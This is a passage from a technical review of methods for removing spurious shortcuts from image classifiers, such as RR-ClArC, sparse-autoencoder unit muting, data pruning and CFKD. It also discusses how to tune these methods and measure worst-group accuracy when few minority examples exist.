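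For a linear last layer with weights w, the gradient is w itself and the penalty is (w·h)². In the earlier example of plumage and background, all weights with the same value m of aw₁ + bw₂ had the same loss, so the labels didn't determine which to use. The penalty does, because with h = (0, 1) for the background it equals w₂², which among these weights is zero only for (m/a, 0). But h can't be computed from the training images in that example, since the only difference they provide, between waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, is (2a, 2b). The direction has to come from other pictures, such as edited ones or possibly landscapes without birds.

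Dreyer and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets with three networks. For hand X-rays, classified by the child's age, they brightened images of one class. For skin lesions, they hid a message in the least significant bits of the pixels, a barely visible change. For ImageNet, they added a timestamp to images of one class. For CelebA, they used an existing shortcut, in which a visible collar counts as evidence against blond hair. Each cell below gives accuracy on clean test images, then accuracy on test images with the spurious feature.

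| | Standard training | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, VGG-16 | 78.8% / 49.8% | 78.9% / 77.4% | 78.8% / 77.7% |
| Bone age, ResNet-18 | 75.1% / 46.3% | 75.0% / 70.7% | 71.1% / 74.2% |
| Bone age, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2% / 44.3% | 65.2% / 35.1% | 77.6% / 70.3% |
| ISIC, VGG-16 | 76.2% / 34.9% | 75.1% / 49.0% | 74.3% / 57.0% |
| ISIC, ResNet-18 | 81.8% / 56.8% | 60.8% / 59.9% | 78.5% / 71.2% |
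| ISIC, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2% / 62.9% | 19.7% / 29.6% | 78.7% / 75.6% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 68.7% / 43.5% | 68.3% / 62.6% | 68.5% / 62.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 66.7% / 52.9% | 67.0% / 61.7% | 66.5% / 64.0% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9% / 53.2% | 74.1% / 54.6% | 73.9% / 70.8% |
| CelebA, VGG-16 | 93.7% / 82.8% | 56.6% / 60.8% | 93.6% / 92.6% |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 96.8% / 58.3% | 96.5% / 64.4% | 95.8% / 75.3% |
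| CelebA, EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6% / 58.3% | 96.8% / 55.0% | 92.0% / 77.6% |

RR-ClArC raised accuracy on images with the feature by 10 to 28 points and did at least as well as P-ClArC in every row. P-ClArC nearly matched RR-ClArC in some rows and did worse than standard training in others. A-ClArC's accuracy was usually between that of standard training and that of RR-ClArC.

Part of the shortcut often remained. For ResNet-18 on the skin lesions, Dreyer and colleagues measured the share of images with the feature for which a small step along h would raise the output. RR-ClArC reduced this share from 100% to 76%, and 50% would indicate no consistent effect.

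RR-ClArC was also compared with an older method that penalises sensitivity to marked regions of the image. The older method needs a mask for every image, and it left VGG-16's accuracy on brightened X-rays at 49.8% because brightness has no specific region to mark. A concept vector needs only a yes-or-no label for each image and can represent a feature that covers the whole image. RR-ClArC still needs validation data to choose λ.

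### How many examples the direction needs

A simple calculation shows how the accuracy of the direction depends on the number of examples. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from an experiment. Suppose the layer has d = 512 units, the activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the feature shifts the mean by a vector of length Δ = 8. With n images on each side, the estimated difference is the true shift plus noise with a variance of 2/n in each unit. The expected squared length of that noise is 2d/n, so the cosine between the estimated and the true direction is approximately

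$$\rho\approx\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\Delta^2+2d/n}}$$

If a later layer responds to the feature along its true direction, projecting out the estimated direction leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of that response.

| Images on each side | Cosine with the true direction | Share of the feature's effect left after projection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 62% |
| 25 | 0.78 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 14% |
| 500 | 0.98 | 3% |

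The two sides can have different numbers of images. With n₁ images that show the feature and n₀ that don't, the noise term becomes d(1/n₁ + 1/n₀). The cosine is 0.62 with ten patched and ten unpatched lesions, and rises to 0.74 with ten patched and 1,000 unpatched. When few images show the feature, it therefore helps to use all the images in the class that don't.

The result also depends on the layer and on how strongly it represents the feature. ResNet-50's last layer receives 2,048 features, so reaching the same cosine would take four times as many images with the other assumptions unchanged. A shift of 8 is large because it separates the two sets of images by eight standard deviations along the true direction. With a shift of 4, 25 images on each side give a cosine of only 0.53. However, real activations are correlated and vary mostly along a few directions, so the noise may have fewer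 effective dimensions than the layer has units.

An imprecise direction is a bigger problem when the method retrains part of the network. After projection with 25 images on each side, what remains of the feature still separates the two sets by five standard deviations. P-ClArC leaves the later layers unchanged, which limits the effect of this remainder, but retrained layers could increase their weights on it and restore the shortcut. This fits Dreyer and colleagues' finding that RR-ClArC worked best with the covariance formula, which gave the most accurate directions.

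### Muting units instead of removing a direction

Ahsan and colleagues' 2026 method, which the earlier sections mentioned only for its DFR comparison, looks for individual units that stand for the spurious feature. An ordinary unit often responds to several things at once, so switching it off would also remove core features. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations using a larger number of units, few of which are active for any one image. Its loss is

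$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert^2+\lambda\,\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{H}|u_{ij}|$$

where x_i is the activation vector of image i in the layer before the classifier's last one, x̂_i its reconstruction and u_ij the activation of new unit j. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second, with λ = 0.7, keeps most of the new units near zero. Once the autoencoder has trained on the activations of the training images, the method has three steps.

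1. Compute the correlation of each new unit with the presence of the spurious feature over a small labelled set.
2. Set the units with the highest correlations to zero. In the main experiments, this was 1% of the units.
3. Reconstruct the activations from the remaining units and pass them to the original last layer, without changing its weights.

The autoencoder needs no group labels, and the labelled images serve only to pick out units, which may explain why so few labelled images are enough. With 50 images, the sample correlation of an unrelated unit has a standard error of about 0.14, so only about one unrelated unit in 100 exceeds 0.33, and a unit with a true correlation of 0.8 stands out. By contrast, estimating a direction from the same 50 images requires estimating a number for every unit in the layer.

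Ahsan and colleagues tested the method with labels from both classes and with labels from only one. The comparison below shows worst-group accuracy. In it, the one-class version uses half as many labelled images as DFR.

| | Standard training | Muting, 25 in each of two groups | DFR, 25 in each of four groups | Muting, 200 in each of two groups | DFR, 200 in each of four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
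| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.3% | 20.6% | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 51.6% | 47.0% | 57.1% | 66.1% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 81.8% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 45.6% | 58.4% | 47.4% | 57.0% |

For a ResNet-50 classifying skin lesions, muting with 50 benign images more than doubled worst-group accuracy, and DFR needed 800 labelled images to get close to that result. Adding labels from the malignant class barely improved muting, which reached 74.9% worst-group accuracy with 25 images in all four groups.

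Muting gave weaker results on AlexNet, an older and smaller network. On Waterbirds, DFR did better than muting at both label counts, and training on a balanced subset reached 72.1% with 200 images per group. More labels hardly helped muting, so the number of labels was probably not what limited it. Ahsan and colleagues say that results hold steady across label counts when specific units clearly encode the shortcut, as in the ResNet-50 trained on skin lesions. AlexNet may not separate the shortcut from other features as cleanly.

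The test sets had only 100 images per group, so an accuracy near 74% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. The spreads in the paper do not include this error because they measure variation between three training runs. The gap between 74.3% and 20.6% is far larger than this margin, but the gap between 81.8% and 78.4% on Waterbirds is well within it.

The source of the malignant lesions with a patch is also unclear. The labelled and test sets together need 300 of them, which the archive could hardly supply at the stated rate of 0.5%. Some of the patches may have been pasted on, as in Le and colleagues' earlier data.

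The paper is inconsistent about which class was labelled in the one-class version on Waterbirds. The labelled images were waterbirds on both backgrounds according to the table caption and the description of the experiment, but landbirds according to the discussion of the results. Either class would include minority images (waterbirds on land or landbirds on water), so the skin-lesion result is better evidence that the method can do without minority groups, at least for picking out the units.

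On Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, muting the first units raised accuracy sharply, and accuracy then stayed level until more than 70% of units were muted. Ahsan and colleagues therefore argue that choosing what percentage of units to mute doesn't require a separate validation set.

### Starting from images on which the model relies on the feature

A unit that detects patches may have no influence on the prediction. The 2026 method by Le and colleagues therefore starts from images on which the trained model relies on the spurious feature. It uses these images to identify units in an intermediate layer that are highly relevant to the predictions, then regularises the influence of those units during training. The user judges that the feature should not affect the prediction. Le and colleagues report better robustness without additional group-balanced held-out data or annotations.

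This kind of method depends heavily on the choice of images. In an image of a benign lesion with a patch, both the lesion and the patch are evidence for "benign", so the units most relevant to the prediction could represent either one. If the lesion alone is hard to classify, the patch probably determines the prediction, and the most relevant units are more likely to represent the patch.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) also reduces the number of examples needed. It compares ways of correcting a network with a small cleansed set. In its tests, the spurious pattern still appears with the correct class, so a network that relies on the pattern is more accurate on images that contain it. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this reliance only marginally and widened the accuracy gap between images with and without the pattern. The paper's method brought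 the two accuracies close together, so a small set can be enough to correct a network even when ordinary fine-tuning on it is not.

*SpurCon* (2026), a method for medical images, uses a few annotated images to predict the spurious feature for the rest of the training data, much as Spread Spurious Attribute does. Its scores largely level off after a small number of annotated images. *BiasFlow* (2026) also penalises the network's internal representation but, like Group DRO, needs the value of the spurious feature during training. Adding its penalty to Group DRO improved results by 12.5 points on a version of CelebA and 13.3 on UrbanCars. Suppressing a feature in the representation can therefore help even when all the labels are available.

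### How few examples create a shortcut

A few images can also be enough to cause a shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim (2025) found this in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, using CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They drew a line through the centre of 100 images from one class, which is 2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set. At test time, they drew the same line on every image of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

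The outcome depended on which 100 images had the line. Before adding it, Mulchandani and Kim measured how hard each image was from an early stage of training, using the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label:

$$\lVert p(x)-y\rVert_2$$

Here p(x) is the vector of predicted class probabilities, and y has a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The network misclassified almost all of the test images with a line when the 100 hardest images had the line, and almost none when the 100 easiest had it. In the second case, the network used the line during the first passes through the data and later stopped.

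The gradient of the logistic loss may explain why. If the core feature gives an image a score of z for its correct class, the image raises the weight on the line in proportion to σ(−z). An easy image with z = 4 contributes 0.018, and a hard one with z = −1 contributes 0.73, about 40 times as much. Once a network classifies the easy images by their core features, relying on a line in those images can't lower the loss much further.

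The same pattern appeared in CelebA portraits. The task was to classify gender, 10% of the men wore glasses, and the training data contained no women with glasses. Removing the 10% of men with glasses who were hardest to classify greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, but removing up to 97% of the men with glasses, starting with the easiest, brought no improvement. The hard images are therefore the first place to look for spurious-positive examples in the stricter sense.

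Mulchandani and Kim also turned the finding into a method that removes the hardest images of each class and trains a new network on the rest, without group labels or tuning. This improved accuracy on women with glasses, a group with no training images. The earlier proof that selecting images can't help in Waterbirds-100% doesn't apply here, because 90% of the men wore no glasses and the network could learn gender from them.

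The method works without labels only if images with the spurious feature are spread evenly over easy and hard ones, as they were with glasses. In Waterbirds, the background makes most majority-group images easy, so the hardest images are mainly from the minority groups, which the network needs to train on. In that case, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels and remove the hardest examples from the majority groups only, reaching a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds and 75.9% on MultiNLI. To check roughly which case applies, one could compare the difficulty of a few dozen images that show the feature with that of other images in the class.

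The images have to be removed before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) took networks that had already learned a rare shortcut and trained them for another 70 passes without the images responsible. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the feature about as much as before. This matches Xue and colleagues' proof for linear models, in which examples without the feature leave its weight unchanged. A network already in use therefore needs either full retraining or a method that acts on the feature directly.

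### Does suppression also remove the core feature?

Projecting out the spurious direction removes everything that lies along it, including part of the core feature if the core and spurious directions overlap. If their cosine is c, a share 1 − c² of the core feature's effect remains on a layer that responds along the core direction. That share is 91% at a cosine of 0.3, 64% at 0.6, and 19% at 0.9.

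P-ClArC assumes that the direction of the spurious concept is at right angles to the directions of all other concepts. Bareeva and colleagues consider this rare in practice and report strong correlations between the directions of spurious features and those of other concepts. In their example, a horse classifier uses hurdles as a shortcut. Its direction for hurdles overlaps with its direction for stripes, so suppressing hurdles may make it harder for the classifier to tell horses from zebras.

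Dreyer and colleagues' results support the objection in the case of projection. P-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean images by 13 to 65 points in four of the 12 tests, and by at most about one point in the other eight. The worst case was EfficientNet-B0 on skin lesions, where accuracy fell from 84.2% to 19.7%. RR-ClArC never lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 5.5 points. It probably does better because retraining lets the later layers make more use of other features, whereas P-ClArC passes altered activations to layers that weren't trained on them.

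Muting units can do the same damage. Le and colleagues found in 2023 that some features alternate between lesion and patch, and muting one of these removes lesion information from every image without a patch. A sparse autoencoder may split such a feature into two units, one for each role, so that only the patch unit has to be muted. In Ahsan and colleagues' tests with 50 benign lesions, the average group accuracy of the ResNet-50 rose from 71.6% to 82.1%, so any loss of core information was smaller than the gain. But they don't report the four groups separately, so accuracy could have fallen in one of the large groups even though the average rose.

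*Out of Spuriousity* (2024) concludes from its experiments that a fully trained network contains a smaller network that uses only core features. Its method removes parameters from a trained network, without using group labels, to reduce the network's reliance on spurious features. On CelebA, the best results came from removing 40% to 50% of the parameters. Average accuracy changed little up to 70%, and beyond that both average and worst-group accuracy fell.

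That conclusion may not hold for every dataset, because a network can also lose core information during training. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on data with and without a shortcut, layer by layer. Early layers contribute to the shortcut mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and late layers mostly by discarding the core feature. Suppressing the spurious feature in a late layer cannot restore what that layer has already discarded. The size of each effect varies with the dataset and the network. Dreyer and colleagues always used the last convolutional layer, and they call the choice of layer an open question.

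A feature can be spurious for one class but essential for another. A timestamp shouldn't help a network recognise a tench, a fish, but similar digits are part of a digital clock. In Dreyer and colleagues' ImageNet test, P-ClArC and A-ClArC lowered accuracy on classes such as digital clocks. RR-ClArC can apply its penalty to the "tench" output alone, and when it did, accuracy on the other classes stayed about the same.

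Bareeva and colleagues make projection conditional for the same reason. Their method, R-ClArC, first runs the network normally, then projects out a spurious feature's direction only if the network predicts a class linked to that feature or a separate detector finds the feature in the image. They report that this does less harm than unconditional projection and keeps reliance on the spurious features low. But the detector is another classifier to train, and if it misses a patch, R-ClArC leaves the shortcut active for that image.

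## Choosing settings and measuring success when minority examples are scarce

Almost every method described so far has settings, such as the strength of RR-ClArC's penalty or the number of training passes for the first network in Just Train Twice. Researchers usually try several values and keep the model that does best on validation data. If those data contain few minority examples, or if nobody has labelled them, the best-scoring model may be the one that relies most on the shortcut.

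### Group labels used only for tuning

*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) measMeasured what happens when these labels are missing. Its supplement lists 20 methods and the labels each one needs. Sixteen of them train without group labels, but nine of those sixteen need group labels in the validation data, including Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure, EIIL and SELF.

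Without group labels, the obvious criterion for choosing settings is average accuracy on validation data from the same source as the training data, which contain the same shortcut. If 5% of the images are minority examples, losing one point of accuracy on the majority cancels a 19-point gain on the minority in the average.

Early stopping adds a second problem, because a rule that stops training when average accuracy no longer improves can stop just as the network is moving away from the shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues followed a network through its training on Waterbirds. For part of the training, accuracy on minority images kept rising while accuracy on majority images fell, and average accuracy dipped until majority accuracy recovered.

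They call their measure of the loss the price of unawareness. If WGA(γ) is the worst-group accuracy on test data with settings γ, and γ_avg are the settings with the highest average validation accuracy, then

$$\text{price of unawareness}=\frac{\max_{\gamma}\mathrm{WGA}(\gamma)}{\mathrm{WGA}(\gamma_{\text{avg}})}$$

A ratio of 1 means selecting settings by average accuracy loses no worst-group accuracy. The numerator uses the settings that do best on the test data, so it is an upper limit on what group labels in the validation data could achieve. In the table, "selected" is worst-group accuracy with the settings chosen by average accuracy, and "mean" is worst-group accuracy averaged over all settings tried. Learning from Failure trains two networks together and gives the second more weight on images where the first has a high loss. MaskTune covers the image regions that a trained network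 relied on, then trains the network for one more pass.

| | Waterbirds: selected | Price | Mean | CelebA: selected | Price | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 44.9% | 1.03 | 27.2% | 34.8% | 1.01 | 24.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 51.1% | 1.32 | 51.7% | 40.0% | 1.68 | 45.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 44.5% | 1.36 | 49.6% | 37.8% | 1.25 | 41.1% |
| MaskTune | 35.7% | 1.53 | 46.8% | 37.0% | 1.07 | 29.9% |
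| TAB | 55.9% | 1.00 | 55.9% | 40.0% | 1.00 | 40.0% |

On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice did no better than standard training when its settings were chosen by average accuracy. For each of the three methods that have their own settings, a randomly picked setting would on average have done better than the one with the highest average accuracy. Multiplying the first two columns gives the achievable worst-group accuracy. For Learning from Failure this is about 67%, close to the 68.5% that Group DRO reached with all group labels.

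These figures are lower than most Waterbirds results because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues weighted the validation images by the groups' shares of the training data. The released validation set has equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water, so researchers who tune on plain accuracy over that set are using group information without saying so.

TAB (Targeted Augmentations for Bias mitigation) is their own method and has no settings to choose. It records the loss of every training image after each pass, splits each class into two clusters by these loss histories, and repeats images from the smaller cluster until both are the same size. It then trains a second network on the enlarged dataset. On Waterbirds, the smaller clusters contained 41% of the minority images, and repeating them raised the minority's share of the training data from 5% to 66%. The background is then the one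 typical of the wrong class in about two images out of three. This reverses the original correlation and may be one reason TAB scores well below Group DRO.

TAB's price is 1.00 by definition because it has no settings of its own to choose. Its learning rate and ℓ2 penalty come from standard training, where they were selected for average accuracy, and the price doesn't include any loss from reusing them. TAB is attractive when nobody knows whether a shortcut exists. On a bird dataset with no known shortcut, it lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 73.0%, while Just Train Twice lowered it to 69.9%.

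### Selecting by the worst class

Accuracy on the worst class needs only class labels. *Change is Hard* compares 20 methods on 12 datasets, with more than 10,000 trained models, and reports that this criterion is surprisingly effective without any group information. A class's accuracy is a weighted average over its groups:

$$\mathrm{acc}_y=\sum_{s}\frac{m_{y,s}}{m_y}\,\mathrm{acc}_{y,s}$$

Here m_{y,s} is the number of validation images of class y with value s of the spurious feature, and m_y is the number in the whole class. In CelebA, blond men make up 0.9% of all training images but 5.7% of the blond ones. If the validation data have the same proportions, blond men count almost seven times as much toward the blond class's accuracy as toward average accuracy. Networks also tend to do worse on the rarer class, so the worst class is often the one that contains the worst group.

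Selecting by worst-class accuracy fails when the shortcut works equally well in both classes. On validation data with the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, the background rule classifies 95% of the landbirds and 95% of the waterbirds correctly. It would therefore be selected over a network with 90% accuracy on all four groups, whose worst-class accuracy would be 90%. On the released validation set, the background rule would score about 50%, so the better network would be selected. Results on that set therefore make the criterion look more reliable than it would be on a skewed sample.

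### PRUSC

PRUSC (Pruning Spurious Correlations), the pruning method from *Out of Spuriousity*, needs no group labels in the training or validation data. It starts from a fully trained network and clusters the training images by their features in the second-to-last layer. This relies on the observation that, after standard training, images with the same spurious feature lie close together in that layer. In a CelebA network trained to recognise blond hair, the clusters largely matched attributes such as gender, youth and beards, although the network was trained without labels for them.

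The clusters replace group labels. PRUSC freezes the network's weights and trains a mask that keeps or removes each weight. The mask's loss moves images of the same class closer together and images that seem to share a spurious feature further apart. The remaining smaller network should group images by class only. PRUSC works even on a network that has fitted every training image, whereas Just Train Twice needs one that still makes mistakes on its training data.

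*Out of Spuriousity* reports that PRUSC had the highest worst-group accuracy among methods without group labels on Waterbirds, CelebA and ISIC. But PRUSC's clusters can also form around legitimate differences within a class, such as subtypes of a lesion. Tuning its settings, including the strength of the penalty that removes weights, by average accuracy on skewed data would lead to the same problem as before. As with SPARE, the clusters can't help in Waterbirds-100%, where the background doesn't vary within a class.

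### A test with eight minority examples

The benchmarks above have dozens or hundreds of minority images for validation. In their 2026 comparison, Delzer and Bender tested what happens with only a few. Most of their datasets have 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, the spurious feature agrees with the class in 98% of each class's images, which leaves two minority groups with eight training and two validation images each. In the asymmetric versions, one class is evenly split and only the other is skewed, so there is one minority group of this size.

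They used five sources of images. The squares, the smiling portraits with a watermark and the Camelyon17 tissue slides came from the earlier work on CFKD. The fourth source was CelebA, with blond hair as the class and gender as the spurious feature. The fifth was the set of ovarian follicles, which they left at its natural proportions because it has only 1,507 images. For each of the nine versions, they trained one ResNet-18 from random weights and applied five methods to it. CFKD, which generates counterfactual images for a teacher to label, needed no group labels. They gave the other four methods correct group labels. Each cell gives average group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent on test data.

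| | Standard training | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
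| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
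| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine rows and the highest worst-group accuracy in four. It failed most clearly on asymmetric Camelyon17, where it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2% while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender inspected the generated tissue images but could not find the cause. The images looked plausible, but without a pathologist they could not tell whether the teacher had labelled them correctly.

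On symmetric Squares, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3%, but the other three groups then averaged only 65%. It achieved part of the gain by making more mistakes on the majority groups.

DFR hardly changed most of the networks. Delzer and Bender fitted each network's last layer on 32 training images, eight from each group, but most of the networks already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and fitting could barely reduce it. On the follicles, DFR used 372 images, and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly. Worst-group accuracy there rose by almost 23 points.

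### The same test with labels from SpRAy

Delzer and Bender then repeated the experiment with group labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution heatmaps. SpRAy gave no usable labels for either version of the blond-hair task, and for symmetric Camelyon17 it gave labels for only one of the two classes. It also failed on one version of the smiling portraits, probably the asymmetric one. Delzer and Bender write that it was the symmetric version, but their tables include results for that version and omit the asymmetric one.

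For the remaining five datasets, the table gives worst-group accuracy with correct labels, then with SpRAy's labels.

| | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 4.8 / 5.0 | 50.3 / 49.0 | 37.3 / 39.7 | 53.6 / 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 50.0 / 45.2 | 58.8 / 56.0 | 63.0 / 32.2 | 81.0 / 73.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 34.1 / 18.8 | 4.8 / 40.8 | 27.6 / 34.6 | 32.6 / 12.6 |
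| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 60.5 / 57.5 | 75.6 / 38.6 | 65.3 / 32.2 | 54.9 / 34.7 |
| Follicles | 70.8 / 66.7 | 66.7 / 59.3 | 66.7 / 66.7 | 66.7 / 45.8 |

Some of the drops have an obvious cause. On the smiling portraits, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a minority group that actually has ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there. On asymmetric Camelyon17, Group DRO lost its advantage and performed worse than standard training.

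The squares are more revealing because SpRAy's labels for them were nearly perfect. In the symmetric version, about three of the 1,000 labels were wrong, but RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy rose by 21.6 points. In the asymmetric version, about seven were wrong, and P-ClArC's worst-group accuracy fell by 30.8 points. These few errors are unlikely to have directly caused such large changes. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of settings, which depended on accuracy on a few validation images.

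### When four images choose the model

For every method except CFKD, Delzer and Bender selected the model with the highest average group accuracy on the validation data. In the symmetric versions, each minority group has two validation images, so one mistake changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over four groups by 12.5 points. Selecting by average group loss instead made no substantial difference.

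Symmetric Camelyon17 shows how misleading accuracy measured on two images can be. The uncorrected network classified 198 of the 200 validation images correctly, and both mistakes were in the same minority group, so it scored 100% on the other minority group. On the test data, its accuracy on that other group was about 12%, assuming accuracy on both majority groups stayed near 100%.

The standard error of average group accuracy gives a more general estimate. With p_g for the true accuracy on group g and m_g for the number of images,

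$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{m_g}}$$

If a classifier is 85% accurate on each of four groups, and the validation set has 98, 2, 2 and 98 images in those groups, the average of the four group accuracies has a standard error of 9.0 points. Almost all of that error comes from the four minority images. With 200 images divided equally among the groups, the standard error would be 2.5 points.

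Trying many settings makes the problem worse. A model that gets minority images right half the time has a 1/16 chance of classifying all four correctly. Among 50 such models, the chance that at least one gets all four right is 96%, if their mistakes are independent. A much better model, with 85% accuracy on both minority groups, gets all four right only 52% of the time. Real models that start from the same network make similar mistakes, so the 96% is too high, but a long search still favours models that score well by chance.

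This matches what Delzer and Bender found. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC have several settings, including the layer and the type of concept vector, and the search chose badly more than once. On the follicles, the search used the validation data to pick a P-ClArC model whose vector came from a linear classifier's weights, and its test average was 76.6%. The same settings with the covariance formula would have reached 81.1%. On the smiling portraits with SpRAy's labels, the RR-ClArC model that ranked twelfth on the validation data did about as well on the test data as the best model with correct labels. The noisy labels still allowed a good correction, but they kept the search from identifying the model that had it.

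Group DRO and DFR had few settings to tune, and Delzer and Bender think this made Group DRO's results more consistent. With only a handful of minority examples, fixing most settings in advance and comparing a few models is therefore safer than searching a large grid. Rotating the validation set would also help. With ten minority images in a group, five training runs that each hold out a different two would test on all ten, but would take five times as much training.

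CFKD avoids the problem with a different criterion, feedback accuracy, which is the share of generated images for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. A classifier that relies on the watermark produces many images in which only the watermark changes, so its feedback accuracy is low. The criterion needs no minority examples, but it depends on the teacher and on the quality of the generated images.

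### How much weight the comparison can bear

CFKD led partly because of the information it received. As in Bender and colleagues' experiments, its teacher was a network that had learned from balanced data, while the other methods had only eight examples per minority group. Delzer and Bender intended the teacher to stand in for a human expert, which is reasonable for portraits but less so for tissue slides.

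DFR works best with held-out images, but Delzer and Bender gave it none so that every method would start from the same network and the same data. They acknowledge that this probably made DFR less effective. Their networks also lacked the pretraining that DFR depends on when the dataset is small. Group DRO was at a disadvantage too, because they applied it to networks that had already fitted nearly all the training images.

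Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. CFKD's average group accuracies for symmetric Squares, symmetric Smiling, symmetric Camelyon17 and the follicles match those in the 2025 paper by Bender, Delzer and colleagues to one decimal place. The comparison therefore does little to confirm CFKD's results independently. It is better evidence that tuning on two images per group is unreliable, because that conclusion is based on large swings in the results of methods that neither of them had a stake in.

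### Error margins for a group

Test data need enough minority examples as well. For an accuracy p measured on m images, the 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. The last column below gives the average measured worst-group accuracy when all four groups have a true accuracy of 85%.

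| Test images in each group | Effect of one mistake on that group | 95% margin at 85% accuracy | Expected worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | about 22 points | 73% |
| 25 | 4 points | 14 points | 78% |
| 100 | 1 point | 7 points | 81% |
| 400 | 0.25 points | 3.5 points | 83% |

A margin of error of 5 points at this accuracy requires about 200 images. The formula is inaccurate for very small groups, where an exact calculation is better. If a classifier gets two out of two images right, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true accuracy on that group is above 22%.

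Delzer and Bender's test sets are much larger than their validation sets. Squares has 400 test images per group, Camelyon17 has 1,700 and the smiling portraits have 4,850, so chance in the test sample explains little of the variation in those rows. The blond-hair test set has 165 images in the minority group, which gives the worst-group accuracies in the table a margin of error of 7 to 8 points. The follicle test set has only about 150 images in total, so its smallest groups must have few images, and four methods share a worst-group accuracy of exactly 66.7%. DFR's 4-point lead there could come from classifying one more follicle correctly.

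When two models classify the same test images, comparing them image by image gives a smaller margin of error. Suppose that, out of 100 images, only the first model is right on 12 and only the second is right on 4. The difference in accuracy is 8 points, with a margin of 7.7. If the same accuracies, say 85% and 77%, came from two separate sets of 100 images, the margin would be 10.8 points and the difference could easily be chance.

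Even when worst-group accuracy is measured precisely, a report should also include the accuracy of every group and precision, the share of predictions of a class that are correct. *Change is Hard* reports a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. In Le and colleagues' skin-lesion test, for example, DFR raised worst-group accuracy but also called many more benign lesions malignant. At the proportions of their ISIC images, the precision of a "malignant" prediction would fall from about 75% to 47%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to a patient after a false alarm.

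### Testing when a group is empty

If the test data contain no malignant lesions with a patch, no formula can estimate accuracy on that group, and worst-group accuracy over the other three groups does not measure it. The procedure below starts with the best evidence.

1. Collect a small test set of the missing group, preferably from another site where the combination is more common. Even 25 images would reveal a classifier that fails on most of the group, and 100 would give a margin of about 7 points. These images should stay out of training and tuning, and testing should wait until all settings are final. Otherwise the search for settings will fit them, as it fitted Delzer and Bender's validation images.

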